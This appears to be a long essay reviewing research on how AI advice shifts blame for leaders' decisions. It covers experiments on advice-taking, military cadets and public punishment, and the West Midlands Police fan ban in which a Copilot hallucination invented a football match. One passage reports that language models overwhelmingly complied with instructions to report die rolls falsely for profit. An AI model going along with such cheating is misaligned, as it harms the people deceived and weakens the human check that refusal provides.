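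The cover a recommendation provides can also improve a decision. Imagine a president who would suffer badly for looking weak (Cw = 80) but very little for a needless strike (Cs = 20). He would strike at any probability above 20 per cent, which is probably far too low a threshold if we count the people who would die. Advice to wait, with the same proportional changes as in the table, would raise his threshold to 43 per cent. Albright argues more generally that when a decision-maker and society disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is, recommendations can bring the decision-maker's incentives closer to what society wants. This depends on the people behind the recommendation having better judgment than the decision-maker, which is easier to believe of a legislature reforming bail than of whoever writes a chatbot's instructions.

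The two political costs also depend on which mistakes people can see. If a judge wrongly jails a defendant, the mistake stays hidden, because the defendant can't show that he would have behaved well outside. A first strike that destroys the enemy's missiles can likewise hide whether the enemy was going to launch them, whereas everyone sees an attack on a country that waited. This would make Cs lower than it should be and encourage leaders to strike. But the mistake isn't always hidden. The prime minister's came to light because the ship turned out to be repairing a cable.

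This happens only if the leader expects the advice to protect her. If she thinks voters and Parliament will blame her just as much whatever the machine recommended, the threshold stays at 0.60. Her decision depends on the blame she expects beforehand, not on the blame she later receives. A leader who wrongly expects less blame will therefore strike just as readily as one who expects it correctly.

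It also matters who knows about the advice. Defying an AI adviser can hurt a leader only if other people find out, as they might in the United Arab Emirates, where everyone knows that the cabinet has one. A leader who consults a chatbot on her phone can mention the advice if she followed it and keep quiet if she didn't, so she gets protection from blame at no risk. For her, advice to strike would lower the threshold only to 0.43, not to 0.33.

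### Why officials look for cover

In 1986 the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. One strategy he described was "passing the buck", or getting someone else to make a difficult decision and bear its consequences. Christopher Hood added in his 2011 book *The Blame Game* that officials can also protect themselves by following a fixed procedure instead of using their own judgment, which makes it hard to accuse them of judging badly.

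A leader who follows an AI's advice can say that the AI recommended the decision, and if her government always consults it, she can also say that she followed the normal procedure. She still makes the decision, so she can't shift all the blame, but her critics may direct some of it at the AI.

Officials seem to value software partly because it helps them avoid blame. *Blame Avoidance Strategies and the Use of Algorithms in Public Policy*, by the political scientist Georg Wenzelburger, examines Eau Claire County in Wisconsin, where the courts used a program called COMPAS to assess the risk posed by offenders. Wenzelburger read documents and interviewed experts, and found two main reasons for the program's appeal. It gave officials a statistical risk in place of a feeling of not knowing what an offender would do, and it let them avoid blame for decisions that might end badly. They were very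 open to using it even when they understood only part of how it worked.

Wenzelburger's evidence comes from one county, so it shows that the motive exists but provides little evidence of how common it is. The two reasons may also be hard to tell apart. An official who says that a risk score made her more certain could mean that she learned something from it, or that she could use it to defend her decision if the offender killed someone.

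An AI system is in some ways a worse scapegoat than a human adviser. A leader can publicly dismiss an adviser who gets it wrong, but dismissing a chatbot gives people little satisfaction. However, a dismissed general may tell the newspapers that the leader ignored his warnings. A chatbot won't do that, although the company that sells it may have lawyers who make the same claim.

Two experiments suggest that people who want to share responsibility prefer to share it with a human. In one, reported in *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors*, 806 people chose between human and algorithmic advisers on medical and financial questions. They saw the human advisers as more responsible, and this affected their preference for them. When the researchers made it harder to offload responsibility, participants changed how responsible they considered the human advisers but not the algorithms, apparently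 because they had not assigned the algorithms much responsibility in the first place.

Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023), in *Managerial advice-taking*, tested what managers do when accepting bad advice protects them from having to justify an error. They asked 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to forecast sales of walking aids. Each manager received a forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI, and could adjust it. The forecast was deliberately bad, and the managers could see that the adviser's earlier forecasts had missed. A manager whose own forecast was more than 10 per cent off had to write a justification to the board. But in half of the experimental conditions, managers who left the adviser's forecast unchanged would not have to justify anything, however wrong it was.

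When the forecast came from a human expert, managers behaved as blame-avoidance theory predicts. They adjusted it by 5.05 per cent on average when they could not blame the expert, and by only 2.76 per cent when they could. The smaller adjustments made their final forecasts slightly worse. When the forecast came from an AI, the adjustments were about the same either way, at 5.18 and 5.99 per cent. Managers therefore accepted a worse forecast to avoid blame mainly when a person had made it.

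Managers who could blame the AI felt less responsible for the final forecast, as did those who could blame the expert. But being able to blame the AI did not make managers defer to it more. Aschauer and colleagues think managers expected their bosses to accept "the expert told me" more readily than "the AI told me". If so, the managers' preference for human advice depends on what their bosses think of AI, and it could disappear as those views change.

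The results are suggestive at best. The difference between the human and the AI narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.059), and only 23 managers were in the group that could blame a human. The punishment was having to write a 200-character justification, which is much milder than losing an election. The managers also only read a description of the AI on a screen. Those who felt more comfortable with the idea of dealing with such a system were somewhat more willing to leave its forecast unchanged, though this result was weak too. A language model that converses fluently and politely might therefore make a better scapegoat than the AI in the experiment.

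A head of government answers to her party, parliament and voters, and she probably has a good idea of which advisers they respect. In a country where most people think AI is unreliable, saying that a chatbot recommended her decision could make her position worse.

### Sharing responsibility with a machine

A recommendation can protect a leader from blame by others, and it can also make her feel less responsible. Even if she never expects to face an inquiry, she may find it easier to order a strike if she feels that the decision was not entirely hers. Psychologists have long suspected that this is part of why people take advice. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, trained people to different levels on a judgment task and then offered them advice. They concluded that people take advice partly to improve their judgment, but also because they are reluctant to refuse help and want to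 share responsibility.

*Corrupted by Algorithms* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) directly compared advice from people with advice from a language model. In the experiment, 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, so they could lie without being caught. Higher numbers earned more money. Before rolling, most participants read advice from either a person or the model, encouraging them to be honest or to lie.

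The language model's advice to lie made participants lie more, raising the average report from 3.98 without advice to 4.59. Honest reports would have averaged 3.5. Advice to be honest made no difference. Participants reacted the same way to human and AI advice, whether or not they knew the source.

The researchers also asked participants who was responsible for the reported number, on a scale from 0 (entirely the participant) to 100 (entirely the adviser). On average, participants held themselves mostly responsible, whether they knew that their adviser was an AI (an average rating of 28) or a human (27).

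This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people preferred to share responsibility with humans. The difference is possibly that participants in the study by Leib and colleagues did not have to explain themselves to anyone, whereas the managers had to consider what a board would accept. People may be willing to share responsibility with a machine in their own minds but doubt that others will agree.

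The die-rolling experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that sharing responsibility changes behaviour. Participants who assigned more of the responsibility to the adviser did not report higher numbers, but those who thought lying was justifiable or common did. Advice to lie made both beliefs more widespread. An AI adviser may affect a leader more by making a strike seem reasonable than by making the leader feel less responsible. The leader may feel less responsible at the same time, or only afterwards.

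If advice mostly frees people to do what they already wanted, it won't affect everyone equally. A president who wants a war would make more use of advice to strike than of advice to wait. The crisis rule doesn't account for this, because it treats both kinds of advice the same way. But participants in the experiment were tempted by up to three pounds for a lie that hurt nobody in particular, and it would be rash to assume that leaders feel the same way about killing.

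*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people had to share money with a recipient and could involve an AI in deciding how much to give. Those who involved the AI gave significantly less. Participants who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it, as were those who generally cared more about others. This last result is surprising, but it makes sense if people with strong scruples have more to gain from distancing themselves from a selfish choice. The leader who finds it hardest to order people's deaths could then be the one most tempted to share the decision with a machine.

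Onlookers may also see responsibility as shared. In an MIT study, *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It* (2022), people held a biased decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed to the decision. A human adviser's contribution had about the same effect.

### Asking for what you want without saying it

A leader can also influence the advice she gets, and how she asks for it may affect how responsible she feels. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people hand a task to a machine. Participants again earned more for reporting higher die rolls, but this time some had a machine report for them.

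When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When they had to write rules telling the machine what to report for each number, honesty fell to about 75 per cent. When they chose the machine's training data, it fell to about 50 per cent. When they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. Vaguer instructions made it easier for participants to get false reports from the machine without explicitly asking for them.

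The experiment concerns delegation, and a leader who consults an AI adviser still makes the decision but delegates the analysis. A prime minister who would never order her staff to exaggerate the threat from a ship might ask a chatbot for the strongest case for sinking it. She could then read the one-sided answer as an impartial assessment and feel that she had only asked a question.

Vague requests to human staff have the same attraction, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. But when the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, even though complying would have earned them money, while the language models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did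 not eliminate it. Those models are old now, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, when an intelligence analyst objects to slanting a report, the objection helps remind the leader that the decision is hers, and she loses that reminder if she asks a machine that complies.

### Military cadets and AI advice

The experiments so far have involved managers, members of the public and people training to be officers. Researchers have no access to heads of government facing a real crisis, and the trainee officers are the closest substitute they have studied.

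In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of harming others. The published version (2025) reports that the cadets said they felt less responsible when they worked with an AI. An indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens, rose when the choice was morally difficult. People's statements about their responsibility may therefore be a poor guide to how much control they feel they have. A leader who says the machine shared the decision could be more aware of her own part in it than she admits.

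Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied whether advice changes such choices when people have known the adviser for months. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a human or a humanoid robot adviser. They then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. About half of the cadets moved towards that option, 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one.

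The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even though more people would die in total. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer the first time, 28 changed it again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answer. This is alarming if we think of them as future commanders, but every cadet received advice, so we don't know how many would have changed their minds simply because someone asked them again. The cadets were also about 19 years old on average and knew that nobody would die. A president with firm views about the enemy may be much harder to persuade, or may listen only to advice that agrees with those views.

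The largest of the military experiments, reported in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), had more reassuring results. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

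In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. Both groups were much more likely to reject correct AI advice, which cadets did in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent.

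The cadets were less likely than the civilians to accept wrong advice, which is some reassurance to people who worry that soldiers will do whatever a computer recommends. But they were no better at avoiding the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice about an aircraft, which can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in decision-making and AI explains the difference. They can't prove this, partly because they surveyed the civilians in 2022, before ChatGPT had become part of everyday life, and the cadets in 2025. If training is the reason, the result offers little reassurance about heads of government, most of whom have had no such training.

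The experiment also did not measure responsibility, and participants had no reason to follow the machine to protect themselves from blame, because nobody was going to question a cadet about a misidentified aircraft. A prime minister who expects two days of questions in Parliament does have that reason, even if she is just as good as the cadets at spotting the machine's mistakes.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made hardly any difference. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible for advice about aircraft, but a leader deciding whether to start a war has no comparable test results, so she will probably rely on the system's general reputation. A good reputation is weak evidence that the system is right this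 time, but it makes it easier for her to use the advice to deflect blame.

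## Whether the public blames a leader less for following AI advice

Leaders can use a machine's advice to deflect blame only if other people accept the excuse. After the cable ship sinks, voters and members of Parliament will hear that an AI adviser recommended the attack. Some may think the prime minister did what any sensible person would have done, and others may think she let a computer make a decision she was elected to make. Researchers have tested such reactions by describing a bad decision to members of the public, varying who or what advised it, and measuring how harshly participants judge the decision-maker.

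### Paying to punish a selfish choice

Blaming someone in a survey costs nothing, so the answers may be a poor guide to what people would actually do. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) therefore made people pay to punish. They first had 60 people choose between two ways of dividing 100 points, worth £4. The selfish option gave the chooser all 100 points, and the generous one gave 40 of them to a carbon-offset charity. Some people chose without advice, while others first read a recommendation for one of the options, written by GPT-4 or by a person.

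A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices. They knew what the advice had recommended and whether a human or an AI had written it, but they did not see the text. Each of them had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishing a chooser, who lost three points for every point spent. The average amounts they spent on punishing a selfish choice were:

| Advice the chooser had read | Points spent on punishment |
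|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| AI, recommending the selfish option | 4.33 |
| Human, recommending the selfish option | 4.35 |
| AI, recommending the generous option | 6.03 |
| Human, recommending the generous option | 6.21 |

Following selfish advice reduced the average fine by about a fifth, from 65 pence to 52. Ignoring advice to be generous increased the fine by a little over a tenth. This fits a long-standing theory in psychology that people judge an act less harshly when something outside the person seems to have caused it, and more harshly when the person resisted pressure to do better.

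Punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from a human or an AI. Leib and colleagues had expected human advice to protect people from punishment better, because an adviser with intentions can take on more of the guilt. Their sample gave about a 91 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one point, and the difference after selfish advice was 0.02.

The evaluators did assign slightly more responsibility to human advisers than to AI advisers. On a scale from 0 (entirely the chooser's) to 100 (entirely the adviser's), their average was 37.79 when a chooser had followed selfish advice from a human and 35.74 when the advice came from an AI. The difference of about two points may have been too small for them to pay to act on it. They were also asked to divide responsibility between the chooser and the adviser, but could punish only the chooser. Voters are in a similar position after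 a disaster, since they can remove the prime minister but not the AI that advised her.

Evaluators may also dislike people who ignore advice, whatever it recommends. They spent 1.92 points punishing a generous choice made without advice, and about 2.2 points when the chooser had been generous despite advice to be selfish. The difference is tiny, but it gives no reason to think people reward someone for rightly overriding an adviser.

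### A judge who follows the algorithm

An American experiment about a judge comes closer to the position of a leader ordering an attack than the case of taking money from a charity does, because the judge holds public office and makes an honest mistake. In the scenario, the judge gives a man convicted of repeated drunk driving probation instead of prison, and the man drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian.

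In one version of the story, the judge decided alone. In the others, the judge had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed advice to grant probation or ignored advice to imprison the man. Across two samples representative of the United States, 2,765 people rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

People blamed the judge slightly more when the judge followed or overrode the algorithm than when the judge decided alone. Following the algorithm added about 9 per cent of the scale, or 0.8 of a point, and overriding it added about 6 per cent. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect. The researchers had predicted that following the algorithm would reduce blame and overriding it would increase blame.

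These effects are small, and the researchers warn against giving them much weight. The advice had no effect on whether people said they would vote for the judge. When the researchers repeated the experiment in March 2022 with 1,423 new participants, the effects pointed in the same direction but were too small to distinguish from zero. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm neither protected the judge nor did the judge much harm.

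There was some sign in the repeat experiment that the averages hid opposite reactions. The researchers measured how much participants trusted experts of various kinds. When the judge overrode the algorithm, those who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33 per cent more than those who trusted them least. When the judge followed it, they blamed the judge about 17 per cent less, though this result was too uncertain to rely on. People who distrust experts seem to have thought it reasonable to ignore the algorithm, and there were enough of them to keep the average blame down.

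If voters react in the same way to a war, the political value of AI advice depends on who a leader's supporters are. A prime minister whose party admires experts might be blamed a little less for following the advice and somewhat more for overriding it. One who campaigned against experts could override it and face almost no extra blame, and might even look foolish for following it.

Participants were also more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on his or her own judgment when the judge had followed the algorithm, and those who said so assigned more blame. The researchers estimated that this view accounted for about two thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm. One participant commented that judges "hold the office".

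The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the total effect in that sample was not statistically significant and the part that came from seeming to give up one's own judgment was under 2 per cent of the scale. This kind of analysis can also mislead if something else, such as a general dislike of the judge, influences both answers. Still, the result suggests how the excuse could backfire, since the more a leader stresses that the machine recommended the attack, the more she draws attention to the possibility that she did not think for herself.

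The public may not treat the two mistakes alike. The judge failed to act by not sending the man to prison, which would have kept him off the road, whereas the prime minister acted when she should have waited.

### Blaming the machine as well

In the judge experiment, participants blamed the algorithm when it had wrongly recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. Yet people who try to shift blame onto a machine usually assume that any blame it receives will reduce their own.

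Other experiments confirm that people are willing to blame machines. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, asked participants about an armed humanoid robot whose guns went off during a raid on a terrorist compound and killed a teenage girl. They concluded that people blame robots through the same processes by which they blame humans. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, which reports two 2021 surveys of 200 people each, compared AI and human agents in bail cases, both as advisers and as decision-makers. Participants assigned as much blame and liability to the AI as to the humans.

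A robot adviser may receive more blame than a human one. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants rated how much blame an adviser deserved for its advice in a moral dilemma. When the adviser recommended acting, the average score was 4.16 for a robot and 3.30 for a human. When it recommended inaction, the scores were 5.26 and 3.39. Only the gap for inaction was large enough to be reasonably sure of. If that gap held in a crisis, the public would blame a machine that wrongly told a leader to wait more than a general who gave the same advice. That would reduce the blame on the leader only if people had a limited amount of blame to divide between leader and adviser.

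The public probably does not blame a leader less for following AI advice. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, on decisions by AI systems that harmed someone. Participants blamed both the developers and the users heavily. Their blame of developers depended mainly on how unfair they thought the decision was, while their blame of users depended more on how harmful it was. A leader who acts on AI advice is a user, so the public would probably blame the leader heavily for a decision that killed thirty sailors.

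Participants blamed the machine itself only if they thought it made sense to blame a machine, and those who did blamed it as much as they blamed the people involved. A government that says the computer got it wrong is therefore blaming something that part of the public does not think can be blamed.

Lima and colleagues found that simple explanations of an AI system's decisions did not change how much people blamed the machine, its developers or its users, unless the explanation revealed discrimination, for instance by race or gender. Those explanations increased blame for the developers and users but not for the machine. A leader whose AI adviser gives its reasons may therefore be blamed no less for a mistake, and may be blamed more if those reasons reveal discrimination.

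### Letting the machine do the work

After the German airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers noticed that its main rival, Lufthansa, had become much more expensive. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, which had supposedly reacted to a rise in demand. The public stayed angry, and the head of Germany's competition authority said that companies could not hide behind algorithms. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) examines whether he was right.

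In one experiment, 149 people at a German university solved ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. For some the agent was another person, and for others it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room did. The computer picked one puzzle at random, and the other participant received the bonus only if the answer to that puzzle was right.

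The person whose bonus was at stake could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. They set an amount for each possible combination of decision and outcome before learning what had happened. On average they gave rewards even for failures, though smaller ones than for successes:

| Type of agent | Reward when the participant's own answer was wrong | Reward when the agent's answer was wrong |
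|---|---|---|
| Human | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| Machine | 8.53 | 12.96 |

Participants who delegated to a machine that failed received 4.43 units (about 44 cents) more than they would have if they had done the task themselves and failed. Those who delegated to a human who failed received almost no more. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine more easily than to another person.

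The evidence for this is weak. The 4.43-unit advantage after failures is only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and Feier and colleagues did not test whether the advantage was larger for machines than for humans. Delegating to a machine also brought 3.22 units more than doing the work oneself when the answer was right. That difference could easily be chance, but it is nearly as large as the one for failures. Perhaps the evaluators thought using the algorithm was a good idea whatever the outcome, rather than forgiving people for failures.

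The participants also did not seem to expect any protection. About 56 per cent of those who could delegate to the machine did so, compared with 46 per cent of those who could delegate to a human, a difference that chance could explain. The main influence on the decision was how many mistakes people thought they had made on the puzzles. Those who thought they had made more were more likely to delegate, as someone trying to get the other person a bonus should.

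### Generals and drone operators

In their experiment based on Sparrow's robot aircraft, Kneer and Christen described a general who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an autonomous AI system. All 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, then rated how responsible the pilot and the general were.

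Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The difference for the general was about two thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), which is fairly large for an experiment of this kind. In the United States and Germany, participants clearly considered the general responsible when the pilot was an AI but were undecided when the pilot was human. In Japan, they considered him responsible in both cases. The average responsibility assigned to the general and the pilot together hardly changed.

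Kneer and Christen conclude that people partly excuse commanders who work with autonomous systems, but their results for the general show the opposite. They also found that people blame a general who sent an AI less than a human pilot who drops the bombs himself, but that comparison doesn't show whether using an AI protects the general from blame.

A machine does seem to protect people closer to the controls from blame. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans, using scenarios in which a mistake killed civilians. The more autonomy the machine had, the less people blamed the drone operator, but they also trusted the operator less. Drone operators may welcome less blame even if they lose some trust. A prime minister would gain little by persuading voters that she was not really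 in control, since they might then question whether they need her.

These results suggest that people blame the human who made the important choice. When the machine does more, the operator has less to decide, and the obvious person to blame is whoever decided to use the machine. This is only an inference from separate experiments that used different stories and questions. If it is right, following AI advice does little to protect a head of government from blame, because the leader both chose to listen to the machine and gave the order.

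No published experiment seems to have tested how the public judges a president or prime minister who follows AI advice in a crisis. The closest research is about decisions rather than blame. *Algorithms and Influence* describes two survey experiments in which the use of AI by friendly and rival forces affected the decisions of American national security experts. An experiment on blame would be easy to run, because political scientists often present people with imaginary crises. In one, they varied how an American president worded a threat to North Korea and what he did when the threat failed, and they could also vary whether AI or a person had advised him.

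Opinion polls offer some indirect evidence. In *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey of 1,976 adults for the Washington think tank ITIF, 79 per cent said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Equal proportions of Democrats and Republicans agreed. A leader who follows an AI adviser formally meets this demand, because she still makes the final decision. But if she defends herself by saying that the machine recommended the attack, people may doubt that the decision was really hers.

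### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. The judge experiment and the one by Leib and colleagues both compared AI advice with human advice, and neither found a difference in how harshly people treated the person who followed it. The MIT study of a biased decision-maker had a similar result. There is therefore little reason to think that following an AI's advice protects a leader better or worse than following a human adviser's. The results conflict on whether following advice from either source protects her compared with deciding alone. Following advice reduced the punishment for a selfish choice by about a fifth, but it didn't make people treat the judge less harshly.

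The kind of wrongdoing probably explains part of this. Someone who keeps all the money knows what he is doing, so the only question is why he did it, and bad advice suggests that somebody talked him into it. The judge did not want anyone to die and faced no temptation that advice could have encouraged. People faulted the judge for poor judgment, and relying on someone else's judgment is no defence against that.

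If the public believes that the prime minister made an honest mistake, the cable ship case resembles the judge's. If voters suspect that she wanted a war to win an election, her case looks more like the selfish choice, and the advice might make them less angry. But participants in the experiment by Leib and colleagues received advice without choosing the adviser or wording the question. Voters who learn that a leader asked a chatbot for the strongest case for attacking may conclude that she talked herself into it.

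Holding office may plausibly also affect how much the public blames someone for following AI advice, but nobody has tested this by giving an ordinary person and an office-holder the same choice and the same advice. The people who divided money with a charity had no duty to anyone except perhaps the charity, and those who solved puzzles had done nothing to earn their position. A judge, by contrast, has a salary, training and a title because the public wants that person's judgment. The same is true of a head of government, especially when the decision is about war.

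In all these experiments, participants also learned about the advice from a neutral description. Real voters would probably hear about it from the leader's spokesman, days after the deaths, while her opponents gave a different account. None of the experiments tested this kind of blame-shifting. A skilful press office might deflect more blame than a neutral description would, but it might also deflect less, because people tend to distrust excuses from those who benefit from them.

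### The protection officials expect and the protection they get

When researchers asked the public about a judge who had followed an algorithm, they found that people did not blame the judge any less for it. Kentucky's bail judges and the officials in Eau Claire County, however, behaved as if advice protected them from blame.

The rule for deciding whether to strike first shows how much this could matter. We can keep its invented starting values of 60 and 40 but replace the invented changes in blame with ones that researchers have measured:

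| Effect of advice to strike | Blame for striking wrongly (Cs) | Blame for waiting wrongly (Cw) | Threshold for striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Invented: following halves the blame, defying adds half | 30 | 60 | 0.33 |
| AI advice on selfish choices, from Leib and colleagues | 48 | 45 | 0.52 |
| Algorithm's advice to a judge | 69 | 46 | 0.60 |

For the last row, the 9 and 6 per cent are points on a 100-point scale, added to 60 and 40. Applying them to a needless attack is speculative, because the experiment covered only a judge who had failed to act. With the most generous of these measurements, the threshold falls by 8 percentage points, and with the other it does not change. A leader who expects the larger protection would attack when she thought the danger was 40 per cent, and the public would then judge her almost as if she had decided alone.

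Officials may still have good reasons for their belief. A county judge in the United States answers to a district attorney, a local newspaper and perhaps an election opponent, rather than to a representative sample of Americans. That opponent can run an advertisement saying the judge ignored a warning. Most people may not care, but the judge has to worry about the few who could end a career. Heads of government likewise fear their own party more than the average voter, and the party may well accept as a defense that the leader followed the recommended procedure.

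Kentucky's judges also had the legislature's backing. Nobody has tested whether the public accepts the law as an excuse more readily than a computer's advice, but it would be surprising if it did not. The closest equivalent for a head of government would be a system that parliament had approved for that purpose.

In other settings, people expect less protection from blame than they could get. Feier and colleagues' participants may have been able to shift blame to the machine, but they made no particular effort to do so. The managers Aschauer and colleagues studied also did not defer to the AI more when they could blame it. Expectations about blame seem to depend heavily on the setting and may have little to do with how observers react.

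Judges can correct such a mistake over time, because they decide many cases and see what happens to colleagues whose decisions go wrong. A head of government may face only one decision about war, and hardly any of her predecessors had an AI adviser. If she is wrong about how much following the AI's advice will protect her from blame, she will probably find out only after the attack.

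## Two cases in which AI became part of the argument over blame

In the experiments, participants learned at the start what the machine had recommended and whether the decision-maker had followed it. In a real dispute, people first have to discover that a machine was involved, and the officials they ask may not know either. This happened in Britain after a police decision about a football match. Inspectors and MPs reconstructed that case almost day by day. The second case, an American missile strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Iran, is far more serious. Much less is certain about it because the Pentagon has not released its findings.

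### A match that never took place

Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, in Birmingham on 6 November 2025, and West Midlands Police expected protests. For an event like this, British police forces appoint a "gold" commander to set the strategy and a "silver" commander to plan the tactics. Birmingham City Council was formally responsible for the decision about away fans and took advice from a Safety Advisory Group that included the police.

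On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in Britain. Copilot returned a match against West Ham United that never took place. Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, described what happened next in a letter to MPs. The manager emailed the result to the silver commander the same day, the silver commander noted it in his plan, and the manager repeated it at the first gold meeting on 17 September. Seven weeks after the search, the force presented the advisory group with a written case that included the match.

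Anyone could have caught the mistake by looking up West Ham's results. The claim was also fairly harmless, because it gave only a date and a competition and did not accuse Maccabi's fans of anything. Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable who took over as gold commander in October, told MPs that the force was not looking for a reason to ban the fans, because it was still planning to receive them when it made the search, and the dates support him.

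The force changed its mind after a video call on 1 October with Dutch police, who had dealt with serious disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. A chief inspector took notes by hand, briefed his superiors, typed the notes into an email eight days later and did not keep the originals. The Dutch police have since disputed much of what the force said about Amsterdam. On 16 October the advisory group decided that no Maccabi fans should attend. After heavy public criticism, it met again on 24 October to reconsider the decision, with a longer document from the force.

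Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, compared that document with the Dutch evidence. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the home secretary, listed eight errors, including these:

| What the police told the advisory group | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain against West Ham, on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match, and a member of the force said it came from Copilot |
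| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | A pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver, and people damaged other taxis |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

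Cooke linked only the West Ham match to Copilot. A month later the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who scrutinise policing, said that a Copilot query had also produced some of the main claims about Amsterdam. The committee relied on confidential evidence and did not list the claims, but it found that some of them were already in a letter the gold commander sent to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban. The document with the West Ham match reached the group eight days after the ban.

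The widely reported match therefore cannot have persuaded the group to impose the ban in the first place, though the less publicized claims about Amsterdam may have contributed. Cooke found that the officers who briefed the group on 16 October did not repeat the letter's errors, but he thought the commanders would have had those errors in mind when they recommended the ban.

### What went wrong without AI

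Most of the failings that Cooke and the MPs described had nothing to do with Copilot. For example, Guildford called the figure of 5,000 Dutch officers a "professional assumption", and nobody had checked it with Amsterdam. The force recommended the ban before consulting Birmingham's Jewish community, although the national Jewish charity it did consult had warned that it could not speak for local people. In early September the force received intelligence that some people in the area were planning to arm themselves against the visitors, but its case to the advisory group concentrated on the danger from the visitors.

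Cooke attributed much of this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever supports a view one already holds. Some of the material in the document had also bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help write the document.

The people involved also passed responsibility for the ban to one another, as officials did long before they could blame software. The elected police and crime commissioner told MPs that it was not a police decision and that accountability lay with the advisory group. The group had relied on the police and accepted their recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for a better justification afterwards. The home secretary said she could not override a police risk assessment.

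The ban would probably have gone ahead even if Copilot had answered every question correctly, because the call with the Dutch police and the anger in the city had already turned the force against admitting the fans. But the AI error was much easier to expose than the others. The inspectors had to interview Dutch commanders and read official reports to find out who had thrown whom into the water in Amsterdam, whereas a journalist could establish in minutes that the West Ham match had never happened. This may be why the match came to represent the whole affair, including more serious failings that were entirely human.

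### "We do not use AI"

MPs asked Guildford about the West Ham match on 1 December 2025. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that the match came from an AI search. On 6 January, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he told them "We do not use AI" and said that an officer had googled the fixture. When the chair asked whether that meant Google's AI function, he replied that he had been told it was just a Google search. O'Hara also said that AI had not been used.

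By then, other people in the force knew about Copilot. One of them told Cooke's inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination", the usual name for a falsehood that a language model presents as fact. Guildford says he learned of this on 9 January. He wrote to the committee three days later to apologise and said he had honestly believed what he told it.

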